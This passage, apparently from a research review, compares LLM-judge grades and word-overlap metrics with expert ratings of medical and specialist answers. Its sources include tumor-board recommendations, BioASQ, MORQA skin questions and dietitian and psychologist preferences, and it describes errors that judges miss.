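The result is less reassuring for comparisons between models, because only 15 of the 45 solutions came from a model working alone. Students wrote the other 30, half of them with an LLM's help. On the 15 model-written solutions, the judge's correlation fell to 0.64. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. It did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but matched none of them on model-written ones. Five other judges showed a similar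 drop.

When Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 models on the same 15 tasks, they had only the LLM judge's scores to compare the overlap metrics with. Spearman's correlation with the judge's ranking was 0.88 for ROUGE, 0.69 for BLEU and 0.63 for METEOR. The metrics separated strong models from weak ones but ranked those in the middle differently from the judge.

In BioASQ, the LLM judge did little better than word overlap because it was a poor judge. The contest's experts grade an answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how much of the known answer it contains, how much of the answer is in the known one, how little it repeats itself, and how readable it is. The judge, GPT-3.5, had the same criteria and the known answers. Its average correlation with the experts was 0.256, against 0.244 for ROUGE-2. On the second quality, ROUGE-2 did slightly better, at 0.41 to 0.37.

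Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its grades did not improve them, and adding six graded examples made them worse. But when Hijazi and colleagues tuned it on expert grades from an earlier year of the contest, its average correlation rose to 0.43. GPT-4 reached 0.42 when given the tuned model's grades along with measures of repetition and readability. The researchers did not report GPT-4's results with the simple prompt, so it is unclear how much of its score came from GPT-4 itself and how much from the tuned model's grades. All the answers came from one group's fairly good systems, which limits how high any correlation could be.

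The botanical study shows that overlap scores can misjudge even short factual answers. One question asked for the color of the hairs under a plant's leaflets, and the reference was "The hairs are white." The model gave the right color in a longer sentence that also described the hairs as dense and semi-erect. The expert gave it 5 for accuracy and completeness, but its BLEU was only 1.7 out of 100. Another answer, which left out one of the organs in a plant description, had a BLEU of 50.6, although the expert marked it down to 4 for completeness. Across all 100 answers, Nainia and colleagues found that ROUGE-L followed relevance (0.34) slightly better than accuracy (0.29).

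### Tumor-board summaries and recommendations

The judges' lead over ROUGE was much larger on tumor-board recommendations than on case summaries. In three of the four sets of summaries, the better of two judge prompts had an average correlation with the oncologists' overall rating of 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for ROUGE. In the fourth set, nearly every summary had a high rating. On recommendations, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.65 for the judge and 0.18 to 0.27 for ROUGE.

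A summary can be good in many ways, and doctors want different things from it. Yim and colleagues found that oncologists often gave high ratings to summaries that differed a lot from their own. A recommendation is easier to call right or wrong, because the board made a decision. In one case, the board thought lymphoma unlikely and agreed to follow the patient with MRI scans. The model Gemma described an advanced lymphoma that had spread to the brain and recommended whole-brain radiation. A reader comparing the two texts can see the conflict, but a correct recommendation in different words might share as little wording with the board's text as Gemma's did.

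For two of the three sets of recommendations, the human raters graded consistency with the board's decision. Overlap with that decision still agreed with their ratings much less than the LLM judge did. So grading against a reference isn't enough to make overlap competitive, although the Chinese skin questions might suggest it is.

The study also includes a medical model, MedGemma-27B, which wrote texts at a German hospital alongside three larger general models. The judge rated it last on all three parts of the case summary and on recommendations. The oncologist rated it last on all but one part of the summary, where it came third. The judge and the oncologist thus both preferred the general models, though those models had the advantage of being larger.

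Judges were less reliable at ranking models overall. In seven of 12 combinations of hospital and task, the judge picked the model that the oncologists rated highest. Picking at random would have matched the oncologists in about three.

### Correctness and preference

Most of the correlations above concern accuracy, consistency with a reference or a grade for overall quality. When experts choose the answer they prefer, they can also take into account how complete, clear or considerate it is. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, a 2023 study done before LLM judges were in wide use, Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. None of the automatic scores they tested predicted the experts' preferences, although some correlated with narrower qualities such as coherence.

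*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's preferences with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in each field, the experts and GPT-4 chose between an answer by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 had no reference answer.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
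|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so GPT-4 got a little over halfway from chance to the level at which experts agree with each other. Asking it to act as an expert added four percentage points, or one question in 25. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more often with lay users than with experts because its makers trained it mostly on lay people's preferences. They report that this difference is highly significant, but the evidence is much weaker if each question counts only once.

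In the written explanations, GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one. The experts wanted short, plain answers that a client could act on, and one psychologist noted that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its agreement with the psychologists on which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%.

MORQA reports a similar result, although its judges were given reference answers. On English skin questions, Gemini's grades correlated at 0.39 with dermatologists' ratings of factual accuracy, but at only 0.29 with their ratings of writing style and 0.23 with their ratings of completeness. A judge's single grade may therefore reflect whether experts think an answer is correct, but not much of what else makes them prefer it.

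Newer judges also struggled to match specialists' preferences in the 2026 comparison of clinical AI tools. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that current judges performed only moderately well on long texts. GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1, so a stronger model is not always a better judge. The judges' performance depended partly on how explicit and objective the target was, which fits the difference between tumor-board recommendations and summaries.

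### Errors that judges miss

The largest gap between a judge and experts on accuracy comes from the tumor-board study. Gemini suggested treatment options for patients with various cancers, and the GPT judge gave them an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The oncologists gave them 2.11 and complained of wrong links to publications, missing next steps, and treatments that were harmful or unsuitable for the patient's cancer. The judge's accuracy grades for all four models' options had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the oncologists' grades, so subtracting a constant from the judge's grades would not have made them match.

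The dietitians and psychologists also caught harmful advice that GPT-4 missed. One dietitian objected that an answer for a person with diabetes should have warned of the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. Both answers were fluent and responded to the question, and GPT-4's explanations tended to emphasize those qualities.

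Judges can also undervalue good answers. In MORQA, Yim and colleagues took one doctor's answer to each wound question and scored it against two other doctors' answers, as if a model had written it. They compared the result with GPT-4o's answers:

| Score (0 to 1), English wound questions | Doctors' answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.61 |
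| Human experts | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The judge and both overlap scores put GPT-4o ahead, while the experts preferred the doctors. In Chinese, the experts preferred the doctors by a much wider margin, 0.98 to 0.66, but the judge still scored GPT-4o higher, 0.78 to 0.66. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4o's answers had three references to match instead of two, the experts' score for doctors is the share of colleagues' answers they found acceptable, and GPT-4o was judging its own writing. Even so, an evaluator relying on any of these automatic scores would have concluded that GPT-4o was better than the doctors.

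An LLM judge sometimes gives the same answer different grades when it is run repeatedly. In the rare-disease study, GPT-4o graded each answer 50 times at temperature zero. Its grades were usually stable, but one answer about whether a disease is hereditary got a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. The physicians had given that answer a 5. GPT-4 had written it, and GPT-4's answers were also the references, so GPT-4o may have been comparing the answer with an identical text.

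Experts can miss errors too. Yim and colleagues describe a tumor-board case in which the oncologist's summary places a lung tumor in the right upper lobe and Gemini's places it in the left. The oncologist gave Gemini's summary 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The oncologist either wrote down the wrong side or failed to notice that Gemini had.
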